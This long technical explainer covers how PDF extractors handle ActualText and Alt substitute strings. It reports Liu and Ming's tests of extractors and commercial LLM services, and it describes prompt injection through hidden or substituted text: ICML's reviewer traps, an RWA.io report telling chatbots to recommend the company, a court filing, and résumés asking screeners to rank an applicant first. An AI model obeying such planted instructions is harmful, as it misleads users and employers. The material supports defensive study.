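| VoiceOver with Safari | iOS 12.4, 14.7 and 15.6 (2019 to 2022) | Speech: the description, then "image" | PowerMapper |
| VoiceOver with Safari | iOS 13.3 (2019) | Speech: the description, then "image, 1 of 1" | PowerMapper |
| JPedal | Sample from 2024 or later | HTML: an image with an alt attribute | IDRsolutions |

An extractor that reads only the content stream will drop almost every Alt, because the descriptions are on structure elements, which it never reads. A photograph has no character codes to extract either, so the output goes from the paragraph before the picture to the paragraph after it, with no sign that anything is missing. Rendering the page and running OCR also loses the Alt, because drawing the page doesn't use it, although a model that accepts images can process the picture directly.

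Whether a language model receives an Alt therefore depends largely on the software that prepares the file. The model gets the description if that software converts the structure tree to HTML and passes on the attributes, but not if it uses only the content stream.

### A labelled description and a silent replacement

If a heading is a picture of the word "Sale" in red letters and its Alt is "Sale", VoiceOver would probably say "Sale, image", as it did in PowerMapper's tests, which tells the listener that the word describes a picture. If the picture has an ActualText of "Sale" instead, the listener should hear only the heading, as with the picture of "Cats and Dogs".

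The same difference can carry over into extracted text. In HTML, an Alt sits in its own named attribute, so a program or a model can tell it apart from the words of the document. ActualText replaces the original characters in the output and becomes part of the sentence, so a false ActualText is harder to notice than a false Alt.

The software adds the label, though, and later processing can easily remove it. For example, another program might reduce the HTML to plain text and keep the contents of the alt attributes without marking them, so the description would look like another sentence from the page.

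Alt can also replace text. PDF allows it on any structure element, including an ordinary paragraph, and software may read the Alt there instead of the printed words. Since there is no picture, the software has no reason to announce an image, and a listener would hear only the Alt, with nothing to indicate that it differed from the paragraph on the page.

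## How extractors apply ActualText, and which ones do

ActualText changes the extracted text only if the extractor supports it. The extractor must replace the characters drawn on the page with the ActualText string and decide where on the page the string belongs. Some widely used extractors do this by default, but many others ignore the string and return the drawn characters.

### The substitution, step by step

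An extractor normally goes through the content stream in order and looks up the characters for each code. Full support for ActualText adds four steps:

1. At a begin marker, look for an ActualText in the stretch's property list. Then use the parent tree to find the structure element the stretch belongs to, and look for an ActualText there and on the elements above it.
2. If there is a string, hold back the characters decoded from the stretch, but keep track of the area they cover.
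3. At the end marker, output the string once.
4. Give the string a position, usually the area of the characters held back.

In the "Drucker" example, the extractor outputs "Dru" as usual. It finds the string "c" at the begin marker, so it does not output "k-". At the end marker it outputs "c" and places it at the end of the line, where the page shows the k and the hyphen. Then it outputs "ker".

Adrian Johnson (2007), not the Duff Johnson quoted earlier, wrote most of this procedure for Poppler, the library behind the text extraction program pdftotext, in *Add support for ActualText attached to span tags*. The patch uses a counter that is zero outside any ActualText, where Poppler adds each decoded character directly to the extracted text. A begin marker with an ActualText sets the counter to one. Until the end marker returns it to zero, Poppler uses each drawn character only to enlarge a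 rectangle. Poppler then outputs the ActualText string with that rectangle as its position. A Poppler developer merged the patch on 9 December 2007, the day Johnson wrote it, with two small changes recorded in *Add support for ActualText entries* (2007).

Extractors also have to decode the string, because a PDF can store it in more than one encoding. Johnson's patch treated every two bytes as one character. That works for most text, but some characters need four bytes, including the mathematical italic k in Moore's formula. Poppler would have returned two invalid codes for that k.

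### Finding a place for the string

The position matters even to someone who wants only the text, because extractors often use positions to work out the reading order and the spaces between words. PDF viewers also use positions to highlight a selection.

Hosny, in *Mis-placed ActualText strings*, reported what happens when the position is wrong. The test file should have given the sentence "This ⁂ is an asterism.", in which the symbol is a triangle of three small stars. Instead, pdftotext returned three lines:

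```
This
is an asterism.
⁂
```

Poppler output the right string exactly once, but placed it after the sentence it belonged in. In a sentence about a price or a dose, the same fault could separate the number from the words that explain it.

A viewer also has to match the characters in the string to the glyphs on the page, and their numbers may differ. Johnson's first version attached the whole string to one rectangle and didn't record which glyphs lay beneath it, so those glyphs disappeared when someone selected the text. *Fixes display for selected glyphs in ActualText span* (Crain, 2012) restored the glyph codes and divided the string among them. If the numbers don't match, some glyphs get no text and others get several characters. In "Drucker", for example, one of the two glyphs in "k-" would get no text.

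PDFium has used a cruder method. It divided the rectangle around the first piece of text in the stretch into equal slices, one for each character of the string, and skipped the remaining pieces. The extracted words are still right, but if the string replaces a long phrase drawn in several pieces, all its characters are positioned over the first piece. A search for the last word of the phrase could then highlight the beginning.

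### Nested strings, empty strings and single characters

Marked stretches can be nested, so the same drawn text can have two ActualText strings. Suppose the outer string is "one" and the inner string is "two". Johnson's patch ignores any new string until the outer stretch ends, so Poppler would return "one". PDFium's code went through the markers from the outside in and kept the last string it found, so it would return "two". A well-made file has little reason to contain two conflicting strings, but a file edited in several programs might.

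Nesting can also go wrong when only the outer stretch has a string. Johnson's patch seems to count every end marker but only those begin markers that have a property list, which is optional. The end of an inner stretch without a property list would bring the counter back to zero too early. Poppler would then output the string, followed by whatever drawn text remained in the outer stretch.

An ActualText can also be empty, either deliberately, for instance to keep a row of dots in a table of contents out of the extracted text, or because some software always writes the key, even with no text to put in it. Johnson's patch accepts an empty string as a replacement, so Poppler would return nothing in place of the drawn characters. PDFium's code treated an empty string as missing and returned the drawn characters, at least for the first piece of text in the stretch. If an empty string covers an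 ordinary sentence, Poppler would therefore drop a sentence that PDFium returns.

When an ActualText string covers only a picture, the extractor has no characters to replace. Johnson's patch outputs the string at the current drawing position, with no width. PDFium's code looked for ActualText only when it processed text, so it would have missed such a string. The developer of LaTeX's `\repltext` command suspected that Adobe Acrobat had the same limit. However, Cunningham found in 2016 that ActualText seemed to work fine on images, but not on real text.

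When an ActualText string covers a single character, an extractor can wrongly add a space after it. The test file in Meyer's *Spurious whitespace added after an "ActualText" segment* shows "aṭa" twice, first in regular type and then in italics. The dot under each t came from a separate font, so an ActualText over the t supplied the complete letter ṭ. Acrobat Reader and Chrome's viewer returned "aṭa aṭa", but pdftotext returned "aṭa aṭ a". The extra space would make a search for the word miss the italic copy.

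### Strings on structure elements

If a structure element with an ActualText includes several marked stretches, the extractor has to record that it has output the string at the first one. Otherwise it outputs the string again at the second.

Even a careful extractor can't correctly extract a single page when an ActualText string covers text on two pages. For example, the best-practice guide has a paragraph that starts on page 4 and continues on page 5. If its element had an ActualText for the whole paragraph, extracting page 4 alone would return words printed on page 5. For page 5 alone, the extractor could repeat the entire paragraph or return none of it, because the string doesn't indicate where the page ends. Writers can avoid the problem by following the older advice to keep each string as short as possible.

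This choice doesn't arise in many extractors, because they read ActualText only from marked content. Johnson described the Poppler patch as support for untagged files, and neither it nor the PDFium code described above reads the structure tree. These programs would ignore an ActualText string on a structure element, though they apply the same string when it's attached to marked content.

### The page that showed "P1%"

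MuPDF, an open-source library that displays PDFs and extracts their text, does read strings from the structure tree. In September 2024 this produced a sentence that no one could see on the page. Jorj (2024), in *Erroneous StructureTree interpretation*, reported the problem after it came up in a discussion about PyMuPDF, the package that lets Python programs use MuPDF. The page showed this:

```
Your document is P1% aligned with
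OSHA standards. Let's change that!
```

MuPDF extracted this:

```
Your document is 82.35% aligned wi
th OSHA standards. Let's change that!
```

OSHA is the US workplace safety agency. PDF viewers, including MuPDF's own, displayed "P1%", and other extractors returned the same text. When Jorj removed the file's link to its structure tree, MuPDF also returned "P1%".

Five days later Sebastian Rasmussen, the developer assigned to the bug, found the cause. An element in the structure tree had an ActualText with the complete message, including "82.35%", and MuPDF had used it in place of the drawn text.

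MuPDF seems to have put the string's characters one by one into the places of the drawn characters, moving to the second line when the first was full. This would explain the broken word "with". The first line on the page has 33 characters, or 34 if a space follows "with", and the first extracted line has 34. Because "82.35%" is three characters longer than "P1%", the end of "with" no longer fit on the first line.

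It's unclear from the discussion which percentage the document's author intended. "P1%" looks like a placeholder that some program should have filled in, so the hidden string may have been correct, but it may also have been left over from an earlier version of the document. An extractor can't determine which from the file.

Rasmussen argued that MuPDF had done nothing wrong, because he read the specification as saying that software should take ActualText into account when it extracts text for searching or indexing. The standard's wording doesn't go that far, but it does allow what MuPDF did. Rasmussen offered to add an option to ignore ActualText. Jorj agreed that this made sense, but pointed out that a programmer doesn't know in advance which files need it. MuPDF's developers also couldn't simply stop applying ActualText, since they had only recently fixed the opposite problem, where extracted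 text left it out.

The option was added in a change dated 10 September 2024, and Rasmussen closed the report in November. He kept ActualText on by default. That default is defensible for a general-purpose library, because a file's author usually adds ActualText to correct the extracted text. It is worse for a program that needs to know what a sighted reader saw, such as one that compares two versions of a contract.

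MuPDF and PyMuPDF apply ActualText unless the programmer sets an option to ignore it. MuPDF's *Structured Text Options* now lists this option as `ignore-actualtext`, and the PyMuPDF equivalent is the flag `TEXT_IGNORE_ACTUALTEXT`. The PyMuPDF documentation describes the flag as ignoring "built-in differences" between the text in viewers and the text stored in the file, but doesn't make clear that it turns off a feature meant for accessibility.

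In a later case, ActualText damaged text that was fine without it. A PyMuPDF user reported in the forum thread *Spaces missing after extracting text with Page.get_text()* that words in a research paper ran together, so that "with HBM-like bandwidth" became "withHBM-like bandwidth". The user had version 1.27.1, released in February 2026 according to PyMuPDF's *Change Log*. Harald Lieder replied and traced the fault to the paper's ActualText, which held two zero-width spaces (invisible characters that mark where a line may break) in place of an ordinary space. The normal spaces came back when the flag was set.

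The page and its ActualText had the same meaning in that paper, so a person reading the extracted text would have understood it. A search for "with HBM" could still have failed. The extractor's user had to find the fault, even though it was in the file.

### Testing 16 programs

Liu and Ming's test of 16 programs and services that extract text from PDFs is the best evidence of how common support for ActualText is, because bug reports show only how particular programs fail.

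They started with the Arlington PDF Model, a set of tables that lists the kinds of object a PDF can contain and the values each can have. A language model went through the tables and suggested places where two programs might reasonably interpret a file differently. Liu and Ming treated these suggestions as guesses to test. They built 532 groups of test files and ran them through several open-source PDF programs. In 154 groups, at least two programs produced different pictures or text, and in 72 of those the difference was in the text.

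Many of the 72 groups shared an underlying cause. Liu and Ming merged those groups and kept only the cases in which the page looked stable but the extracted text differed from it, which left 25 "extraction gaps". These include white text on a white background, text drawn out of order, fonts with missing information, and false substitute strings. Liu and Ming don't claim that the list is complete.

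For each gap they made a one-page PDF with a marker word that appeared in none of the other files. They then ran the 25 files through two groups of extractors:

- Ten programs can both display a PDF and extract its text. Three of them are commercial readers (Adobe Acrobat, Foxit and PDF Expert), and the others are MuPDF, Poppler, Xpdf, PDFium, PDFBox, PDF.js and Ghostscript.
- Six text pipelines produce text for other software to use. These are pypdf, PDFMiner, LlamaParse, OpenDataLoader, Docling and Unstructured.

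For the first group, Liu and Ming compared the text each program extracted with the same program's image of the page, using OCR and then checking every image by eye. Using the same program's image matters because programs sometimes draw a faulty file differently, and a program that draws and extracts the same wrong word is at least consistent. For the six pipelines, they recorded only whether the misleading text appeared in the output.

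Two of the 25 files test ActualText. In one, a string replaces a whole piece of text, as in the example of a page that shows "SAFE" and has the ActualText "FRAUD". In the other, separate strings replace single characters, which can reveal programs that apply ActualText only to longer stretches. A third file has no ActualText but has a false ToUnicode table, like the one that turned R into A.

| What is false in the file | Programs that display and extract | Text pipelines |
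|---|---|---|
| ActualText over a whole piece of text | 5 of 10 | 0 of 6 |
| ActualText over single characters | 5 of 10 | 0 of 6 |
| ToUnicode table | 7 of 10 | 6 of 6 |

Only 5 of the 16 extractors returned the false ActualText, while 13 returned the text from the false ToUnicode table. This is probably because an extractor can't do much without ToUnicode, but can return readable text from most files without the code that ActualText requires. MuPDF, Poppler and PDFium all have that code and belong to the group of ten, so they probably account for three of the five.

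In the 2016 discussion with Cunningham, Duff Johnson called it "typical" for tools that extract or process text to use ActualText. That isn't true of these 16 extractors, and it is least true of the six pipelines, the ones built to pass text on to other software.

The main test's finding that none of the six pipelines returned the ActualText may not hold for every PDF. In a separate check, Liu and Ming put 14 of their gaps, including both kinds of false ActualText, into an existing PDF without changing how its first page looked. They report that at least one of the same six pipelines recovered the marker for every gap. If so, at least one pipeline returned an ActualText that it had ignored in the main test. Perhaps the strings in the second file were built differently, or a pipeline ran with other settings. The main test is more detailed and probably the better guide.

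Both tests also attach the string to marked content, so a program that read ActualText only from the structure tree would have looked the same as one that ignores it. The tests can't show how many of the 16 would have returned "82.35%" from the file that Jorj reported.

Results can also change between versions of the same extractor. Because PDFium dropped its font check, someone who copies English text with a Chinese ActualText from the same file could get English in an older version of Chrome and Chinese in a newer one.

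### An extractor that ignores the strings can still be wrong

Programs that ignore ActualText can't return a false ActualText string, but the rest of Liu and Ming's results don't support calling them safer. pypdf returned neither of the two false strings, yet it returned misleading text for 20 of the 25 files, more than any other pipeline. Both pypdf and PDFMiner returned the hidden text from every file that had text the reader couldn't see, because they extract whatever the content stream contains without checking whether it is visible.

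Of all 16, Adobe Acrobat had the lowest count, 9, and PDFium had the highest, 22. Acrobat's count is low partly because its text export failed on some files, and Liu and Ming counted failures separately from mismatches. Users can notice a failed export, but they still don't get the text.

People who build software on top of these extractors may not know whether theirs applies ActualText. LangChain, a widely used framework for applications built on language models, offers several PDF loaders, each a wrapper around a different extractor. An application using the PyMuPDF loader would normally receive the ActualText, because MuPDF applies it by default. With pypdf, it would probably receive the drawn characters. The developer can switch between them by changing a line or two of code, and for most documents the output would look much the same.

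Liu and Ming found a way to identify an extractor from the text it returns. They combined four of their gaps in a four-page PDF: a false ToUnicode table, a three-column layout drawn out of order, and two fonts with missing information. Each of the 16 extractors returned a different combination of text from the four pages. Two other test files distinguished seven of LangChain's loaders. None of these files contains an ActualText, but a user who can match an unknown service to a known extractor also gets a good idea of how the service treats ActualText. The match is less certain in practice, because a service may clean up the text, split it, or use a different version of the same library.

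## How a false string can mislead a reader or instruct a model

A false substitute string does harm when it changes what the extracted text claims. Liu and Ming set two conditions that the extracted text should meet. Write V(D) for the claims a person can see in a document D, and X(D) for the claims in the text an extractor returns:

- Soundness: X(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it.
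- Completeness: X(D) omits no claim in V(D) whose absence would change the result of the task.

A claim is material if it affects the task, for example by changing the facts in a summary or the answer to a question.

Suppose a landlord publishes a PDF advert for a flat, with a photograph of the living room and text that includes "Rent: $1,200 a month" and "No pets". If the photograph's Alt mentions a private parking space that appears nowhere in the advert, an extractor that returns the Alt breaks soundness. If an empty ActualText covers "No pets", an extractor that accepts empty strings drops the line and breaks completeness. An ActualText of "Rent: $1,000 a month" over the printed rent breaks both, because a false figure replaces the printed one in the extracted text.

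Whether the missing line matters depends on the question. A chatbot that never received "No pets" would still give the right rent, but it might encourage someone with a dog to apply.

Both conditions concern whether the string agrees with the page, not whether it is true. If the landlord had lowered the rent to $1,000 and updated only the string, the string would be true but would still violate soundness.

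The conditions are harder to apply to pictures, because V(D) depends on who is looking. A town council might publish a photograph without a caption and name the mayor in its Alt. Residents who recognise the mayor can tell from the picture who it shows, but visitors can't, so a good description would, strictly speaking, break soundness for some readers. Liu and Ming didn't have to settle this, because none of their 25 test files uses Alt.

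### Outdated, careless and planted strings

A string can become outdated when someone edits the page beneath it. If the landlord raises the rent to $1,300 by editing the finished PDF, the new figure goes into the content stream, but an ActualText over that line still holds $1,200 unless the editing program changes it too. The more text a string covers, the more likely an edit is to fall beneath it. The file in which MuPDF found "82.35%" where the page shows "P1%" may be an example. There appears to be no published count of how often editing leaves old strings behind.

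Other strings cause trouble from the start because someone used the feature carelessly. The zero-width spaces that ran words together in PyMuPDF are one example. A member of the mailing list of WebAIM, a web accessibility organisation, described another, a scanned document whose creator had left the OCR errors in the page's text and put the correct wording in an ActualText on every paragraph. A screen reader would read the paragraphs correctly, but searching and copying didn't work properly. Someone replied that this was "cheating" and an incorrect use of ActualText, since other assistive software, such as a text magnifier, might not use the string. An extractor that ignored ActualText would have done worse on this file, because it would have returned the OCR errors instead of the correct wording.

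An attacker can also plant a false string. In Liu and Ming's study, the attacker controls only the PDF and has no access to the model, the extractor or the user's request. Anyone who sends an invoice, a contract or a manuscript to a stranger is usually in the same position.

The file often doesn't show which of these happened. The $1,000 in the advert could be last year's rent, a typing error or a lure for people who search for flats with a chatbot. An extractor would return the same text in each case, and the person looking for a flat would be equally misinformed.

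### A false fact and an instruction

A model that repeats false information is only doing what the user asked. If someone asks for the rent and the extracted text falsely gives it as $1,000, the model answers $1,000. The false text can also mislead people who listen to the document through a screen reader or paste a paragraph from it without checking.

An instruction in the document works only if the model treats it as a command, even though the user didn't write it. Success therefore depends on both the extractor and how well the model resists injected instructions. Liu and Ming tested only the first kind of harm.

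The best evidence that models obey instructions in PDFs comes from conference organisers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (ICML, 2026) describes how the International Conference on Machine Learning put hidden instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers. The instructions would subtly influence any review that a language model wrote, so the organisers could identify reviewers who had used one after agreeing not to. Shah, who led the effort, told the science news site The Transmitter that it had identified hundreds of these reviewers. The conference rejected just under 500 papers over violations of the policy. Models must therefore have followed the instructions many times, but the success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many other reviews came from models that ignored them.

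A smaller test is harder to interpret. In *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack*, Turrin describes a report on digital bank deposits with transparent text on its cover and on page 9. The text instructed AI systems to credit and recommend RWA.io, which had published the report. RWA.io's chief executive said the company hadn't known about the text. Turrin gave the PDF to four chatbots and asked them to name the leading platform. SuperGrok, ChatGPT and Claude named RWA.io, though Claude also warned that the file contained hidden instructions. Gemini gave a different answer.

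Turrin concluded that the injection had fooled two of the four. But he didn't ask the same question about a copy without the hidden text, and a company's own report might lead a chatbot to name that company anyway. The hidden text also combined its instructions with a plain statement that RWA.io was the leading platform, so a chatbot that gave that answer may have been repeating the claim rather than obeying the instructions.

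Job applicants who hide text seem to prefer false facts to instructions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Their main detector flagged 2,030 of them, about 1%, for hidden text. Over 90% of those hid lists of skills, invented experience, or requirements copied from the job advert, and contained no instructions.

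Zhang and colleagues suggest a practical reason. Screening software often first sorts a résumé into fields such as skills and education, then matches keywords. A hidden skill can go straight into the right field, while the software may discard a sentence asking for the job. Some applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before screening with language models became common. The study didn't measure whether any of this helped them.

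False facts are also harder to recognise in extracted text. Zhang and colleagues tried three general detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had confirmed hidden text. One found seven of the 100 and another found five. Both look for phrases that resemble commands, and a hidden list of programming languages looks like any other line of a résumé. The third found 87, but it also flagged almost all the ordinary résumés.

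### How a substitute string differs from hidden text

Ordinary text commands in the content stream produce all the hidden text in Liu and Ming's test files. The text may be hidden because it is white on white, nearly zero in size, fully transparent, beyond the edge of the page, underneath a later shape, or on a layer that is switched off. An extractor that only decodes character codes returns the hidden text along with the rest.

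ActualText needs no hidden text object. The drawn words remain in the file and on the page at their normal size and colour, and the false text exists only as a property attached to them. Hidden text normally adds to the extracted text, so a model receives both the hidden claim and the visible one and has some chance of detecting the conflict. ActualText instead replaces the visible claim in the extractor's output.

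| Technique | What the page shows | What an affected extractor returns |
|---|---|---|
| White, tiny or off-page text | The normal words | The normal words and the hidden ones |
| Letters drawn out of order | "raptor" | "parrot" |
| False ActualText | The normal words | The string in place of those words |
| False Alt on a picture | The picture | The string, perhaps labelled as a description |

*CrackedPDFs* (2026), a set of test files for detecting hidden instructions, has hidden text in the content stream of every page and none of it in the structure tree. A false Alt instead changes the structure tree and leaves every drawing command alone, so a program that looked only for suspicious drawing would miss it.

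Substitute strings have a legitimate purpose, so their presence alone isn't suspicious. The same is true of some hidden text, such as the transparent OCR layer over a scan, but software can compare that layer's words with those in the scan. Alternate text may not allow such a comparison, because a good Alt entry may share no words with the picture it describes.

Wermelinger (2025), a software engineer at the PDF software company Pdf Tools, applied this to hiring in *Invisible Ink*, a talk at a PDF Association event that September. In his example, a résumé shows an unremarkable line about experience in software design, and the ActualText over that line is a request for the screening system to rank the applicant first. An employer who opens the file sees only the line about software. If the employer's extractor applies ActualText, the model receives the request instead of that line. If the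 extractor ignores ActualText, as all six text pipelines did in Liu and Ming's main test, the request has no effect.

Wermelinger pointed out that a simple command like this is easy to detect, and that an applicant could gain as much by inflating a job title or adding experience. The page might show "Assistant" where the ActualText is "Director". Once the dishonest résumé had passed the screening, the applicant could hand an honest printed one to an interviewer.

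The talk also covered the letters in the table's second row. A file can draw the letters of "parrot" in that order but place them so that the page reads "raptor". As with ActualText, everything stays visible. The technique is awkward for longer messages, though, because the extracted text must include every visible letter. In Wermelinger's longer example, the leftover letters formed meaningless words after the message. An ActualText can contain any sentence, whatever letters are on the page.

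### Names that survive redaction

A substitute string can also reveal confidential content that was redacted from the page. A black rectangle over a name only covers it, so proper redaction software also deletes the characters from the content stream. But any ActualText for those characters is a separate string, and software that deletes only the drawn characters will leave that string in the file.

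In Wermelinger's illustration, the page has a short note to call someone, with a first name and a phone number. The ActualText over the note holds the number along with the person's full name and job. If someone redacts the visible line but not the string, the published file reveals more than the original page did. Similarly, an agency might black out a photograph of a witness but leave Alt text that names the witness.

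This is a fault in the redaction software under PDF 2.0, which says, as quoted by Wermelinger, that such software "shall remove all traces of the specified content". *Legal-Grade PDF Redaction* (2025), a poster from the PDF software vendor Foxit, includes tags and marked content among the hidden objects to consider.

Actual leaks have come through other parts of the file. In one leak, involving a contract between AstraZeneca and the European Union, the page had been properly redacted but the bookmarks hadn't, according to the PDF Association. The association's checklist for redaction software also includes accessibility tags.

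The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *An Examination of the Redaction Functionality of Adobe Acrobat Pro DC 2017* (2018) tested whether redacted text could be recovered from a PDF. Testers put a password in a Word document, converted it to PDF with five different programs, and redacted the password in Acrobat. They could still recover the whole password from the font's ToUnicode table in the files from two of the programs, CutePDF and LibreOffice. Both programs had listed characters in the order they first appeared in the text, so the table kept the password's characters in sequence. Acrobat's separate feature for removing hidden information didn't remove them either. None of the seven tests covered ActualText or Alt, so they don't show whether Acrobat would have removed a name there.

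Redaction software can also remove too much. In a 2020 post on Adobe's user forum, *Redaction removing accessibility features*, a user redacting certain words and phrases from several documents reported that Acrobat had also deleted the figures' alternate text. This prevents the alternate text from revealing redacted information, but it leaves blind readers of the published version without any of those descriptions.

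There appears to be no public report of a real leak through ActualText or Alt.

### What people have found in real documents

There also appears to be no public report of anyone planting a false ActualText or Alt in a real PDF to deceive a reader or a model. The publicised cases used text that is drawn on the page but hard for readers to see.

The best-documented case is from a Connecticut court, where in July 2026 a plaintiff without a lawyer filed a motion containing instructions for any AI system reviewing it to agree with the filing. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the text was in white, 3-point type and that Koebler's news outlet found it in the court's own copies. The decision, quoted in *Prompt injection stories* (Masnick and Moody), also describes tiny white text that remained "ordinary, machine-readable text". The plaintiff called it an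 audit of the court's systems. The judge replied that the court doesn't use AI to process documents, but sanctioned the plaintiff anyway because a filing depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote", which is close to Liu and Ming's soundness condition.

The court noticed the invisible text because the filings had more white space than the plaintiff's other filings. Even invisible letters take up room if they are part of the normal flow of a document. An ActualText string takes up none, so hiding the text there wouldn't have left the extra white space.

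People who hide instructions in résumés also prefer white text. In July 2026 a researcher at Stanford found instructions in 2.25-point white type in several applications for a laboratory job, according to Search Engine Journal. Some of the instructions also told the AI system not to mention them.

The large résumé study can't rule out substitute strings, however. The main detector used by Zhang and colleagues looks for type smaller than 4 points, colours close to the background, and areas of text that put almost no ink on the page. An ActualText string over a normal line would pass all these checks. A second detector uses a model to compare images of the pages with the extracted text. It could detect a false string, but only if the extractor had applied it. The 1% figure comes entirely from the first detector, so it is an estimate of hidden drawn text only.

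The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried. False ActualText is probably still less common than small white text, because anyone with a word processor can make white text, while a false ActualText takes a special tool and fewer extractors read it. An applicant who doesn't know which software an employer uses has good reason to choose white text.

The nearest equivalent attack in use is on the web, where pages also carry labels and descriptions for screen readers. Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants* reports that researchers found attackers hiding instructions to AI agents in these labels and descriptions, as well as in transparent text and type one pixel high.

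## What language models received in tests

A false string in a PDF misleads a chatbot's user only if the service's extractor returns it and the model repeats it. Liu and Ming tested both steps together on seven commercial services, starting in March 2026. They sent PDFs through each company's API, which developers use to call a model from their own programs, and compared the answers with what the pages showed.

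The seven were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3, xAI's Grok 4.2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, Alibaba's Qwen-Long and Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

### From the file to the answer

The files that Liu and Ming used for the 16 extractors held little more than marker words. For the services they wrote new one-page documents, with content a user might plausibly ask about, and built the same 25 extraction gaps into them. There were two tasks:

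- In the summary task, the model gets a short news article and writes two or three sentences about it. One article describes a public library that reopened after a year of repairs. The file's ActualText contains an allegation about the renovation that appears nowhere on the page.
- In the question task, the model has to return a short, exact answer. In one file, which uses hidden text rather than ActualText, the page gives a review code as LARK-27 and the extracted text gives it as LARK-27XQ9.

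The test that placed one ActualText string over a whole piece of text used both tasks, while the test that placed separate strings over single characters used only the question task.

The prompts were ordinary requests, and the false text contained only claims, with no instructions.

Before the test, Liu and Ming opened every file in ten PDF programs and checked by eye that none displayed the false claim. They searched each summary for several keywords that occur only in the false text, and checked whether each answer to a question matched the false answer exactly.

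A model can also get a fact wrong on its own, so the test included a control copy of each document, with the same visible content but no mismatch between the page and the text that software reads. Each of seven services received 36 combinations of document and task, five times each. None of these 1,260 calls produced the false claim or answer, so the false answers in the main test are very unlikely to have arisen by chance.

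### One false answer in ten calls

In the main test, Liu and Ming called each service ten times for each combination of document and task. They count a service as exposed to a gap if the false text appeared in at least one of those calls, on either task. A service that fails once therefore gets the same score as one that fails every time, and a gap tested with two tasks has twice as many chances to count as a gap tested with one.

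Ten calls are also too few to estimate how often a service fails. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate a rate from a small number of trials:

| False answers in ten calls | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 28% |
| 1 | 2% to 40% |
| 10 | 72% to 100% |

A service that repeats the false text in 10% of calls has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of not repeating it in any of ten calls. If that happened on a gap with one task, the service would count as not exposed.

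Most results were either zero out of ten or close to ten. This would be expected if the outcome depends mainly on the extractor, which normally returns the same text from the same file. The division into exposed and not exposed is therefore probably more reliable than the wide intervals imply. But all ten calls used the same file, so they are weak evidence of how the service would handle a longer ActualText or one in a more complicated document.

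### ActualText in the answers

GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 were exposed to all three gaps that Liu and Ming call semantic overrides: the false ToUnicode table and the two kinds of false ActualText. At least two of the seven services must therefore have used software that applies ActualText.

This result is surprising because none of the six text pipelines in the extractor tests returned a false ActualText. Those pipelines evidently aren't a good guide to the software behind commercial services. An employer who screened applicants with one of these two APIs could have received the false job title in Wermelinger's example of a dishonest résumé.

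Gemini 3's API was exposed to at least one of the three overrides, but possibly only to the ToUnicode table, which most extractors rely on. Gemini may therefore not have received any ActualText.

Results are harder to interpret when a model does not give the false answer than when it does. With the commercial services, Liu and Ming could see only what the model wrote. If a model gave the answer on the page, the extractor may have ignored the ActualText, or the model may have received it but used another source instead, such as an image of the page.

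Across the 25 gaps, the services' totals ranged from 12 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. These totals are a poor guide to how a service handles ActualText, because ActualText accounts for only two of the gaps, while hidden text accounts for eleven. A service could have a high total and still ignore ActualText, as pypdf did in the extractor tests.

### The same model by another route

People can reach the same model through the company's API, its web chat or a cloud provider. Other models run on the user's own computer. Liu and Ming tested several of these routes, and the ActualText results differ between them:

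| Route | Exposed to false ActualText? |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's API | Yes, in both tests |
| GPT-5.4, Microsoft's Azure cloud | Apparently yes, in both tests |
| Kimi K2.6, Moonshot AI's API | Yes, in both tests |
| Gemini 3, web chat, up to 80 pages | No |
| Gemini 3, web chat, 120 pages | Yes, in both tests |
| Ollama and LM Studio, on the user's computer | No |

The Azure entry depends on a small inference. GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 gaps through OpenAI and 17 through Azure. Liu and Ming name four gaps that disappeared: text beyond the edge of the page, tiny text, text squashed to zero height, and a two-column page drawn out of order. Those four account for the whole drop, so the overrides remain, though Liu and Ming say only that they "largely persist".

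OpenAI's update had a similar effect. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 were exposed to the same 21 gaps, while GPT-5.5 was exposed to 18 of them. The three that no longer affected it were off-page, tiny and squashed text. Azure and OpenAI both seem to have added a filter for text with an impossible position or size. A false ActualText over normal text would pass such a filter.

The results for Anthropic's models are the clearest evidence that the route matters more than the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 range from a small, cheap model to a much more capable one, but all were exposed to the same 15 gaps. If success depended mainly on how well a model spots a suspicious claim, the most capable one should have done better. Sonnet's total was also 15 through Amazon Bedrock.

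The web chats point the same way. This table gives the totals over all 25 gaps, for one-page files:

| Service | Company's API | Web chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen | 17 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |

Liu and Ming ran the web chat tests by hand. Qwen-Long has no web chat, so they used Qwen 3.5 for those tests, and the Qwen row therefore compares two different models. Every other row uses the same model in both columns. Claude was exposed to four more gaps in its web chat than through its API, so a company's chat product isn't necessarily better protected than its API.

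A user can't always tell which extractor a chat used, even when the chat shows its steps. In one test, Kimi's web chat showed a step that used PyPDF2, an older version of pypdf, but its final answer wasn't consistent with what that library would have returned.

A forum report also suggests that a cloud provider can process a PDF in its own way. In August 2025, Alabdullah (2025) wrote on a Microsoft forum that Azure had rejected a PDF of about 20 pages because the request held 20 images and the limit was 10. Alabdullah hadn't attached any images, so Azure had presumably turned the pages into images. A moderator replied that Microsoft had successfully tested a 160-page PDF of text, and that the error came from PDFs made up only of images. The exchange concerned an older model, GPT-4.1, and doesn't show what Azure did with GPT-5.4.

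OpenRouter is a service that forwards requests to models from many companies. According to its documentation, it uses the model's own PDF handling by default, or Mistral's OCR engine if the model has none. OpenRouter has also retired one of its text engines and now redirects requests for that engine to a different one. A developer could therefore start getting different text from the same PDF without changing the program or the model.

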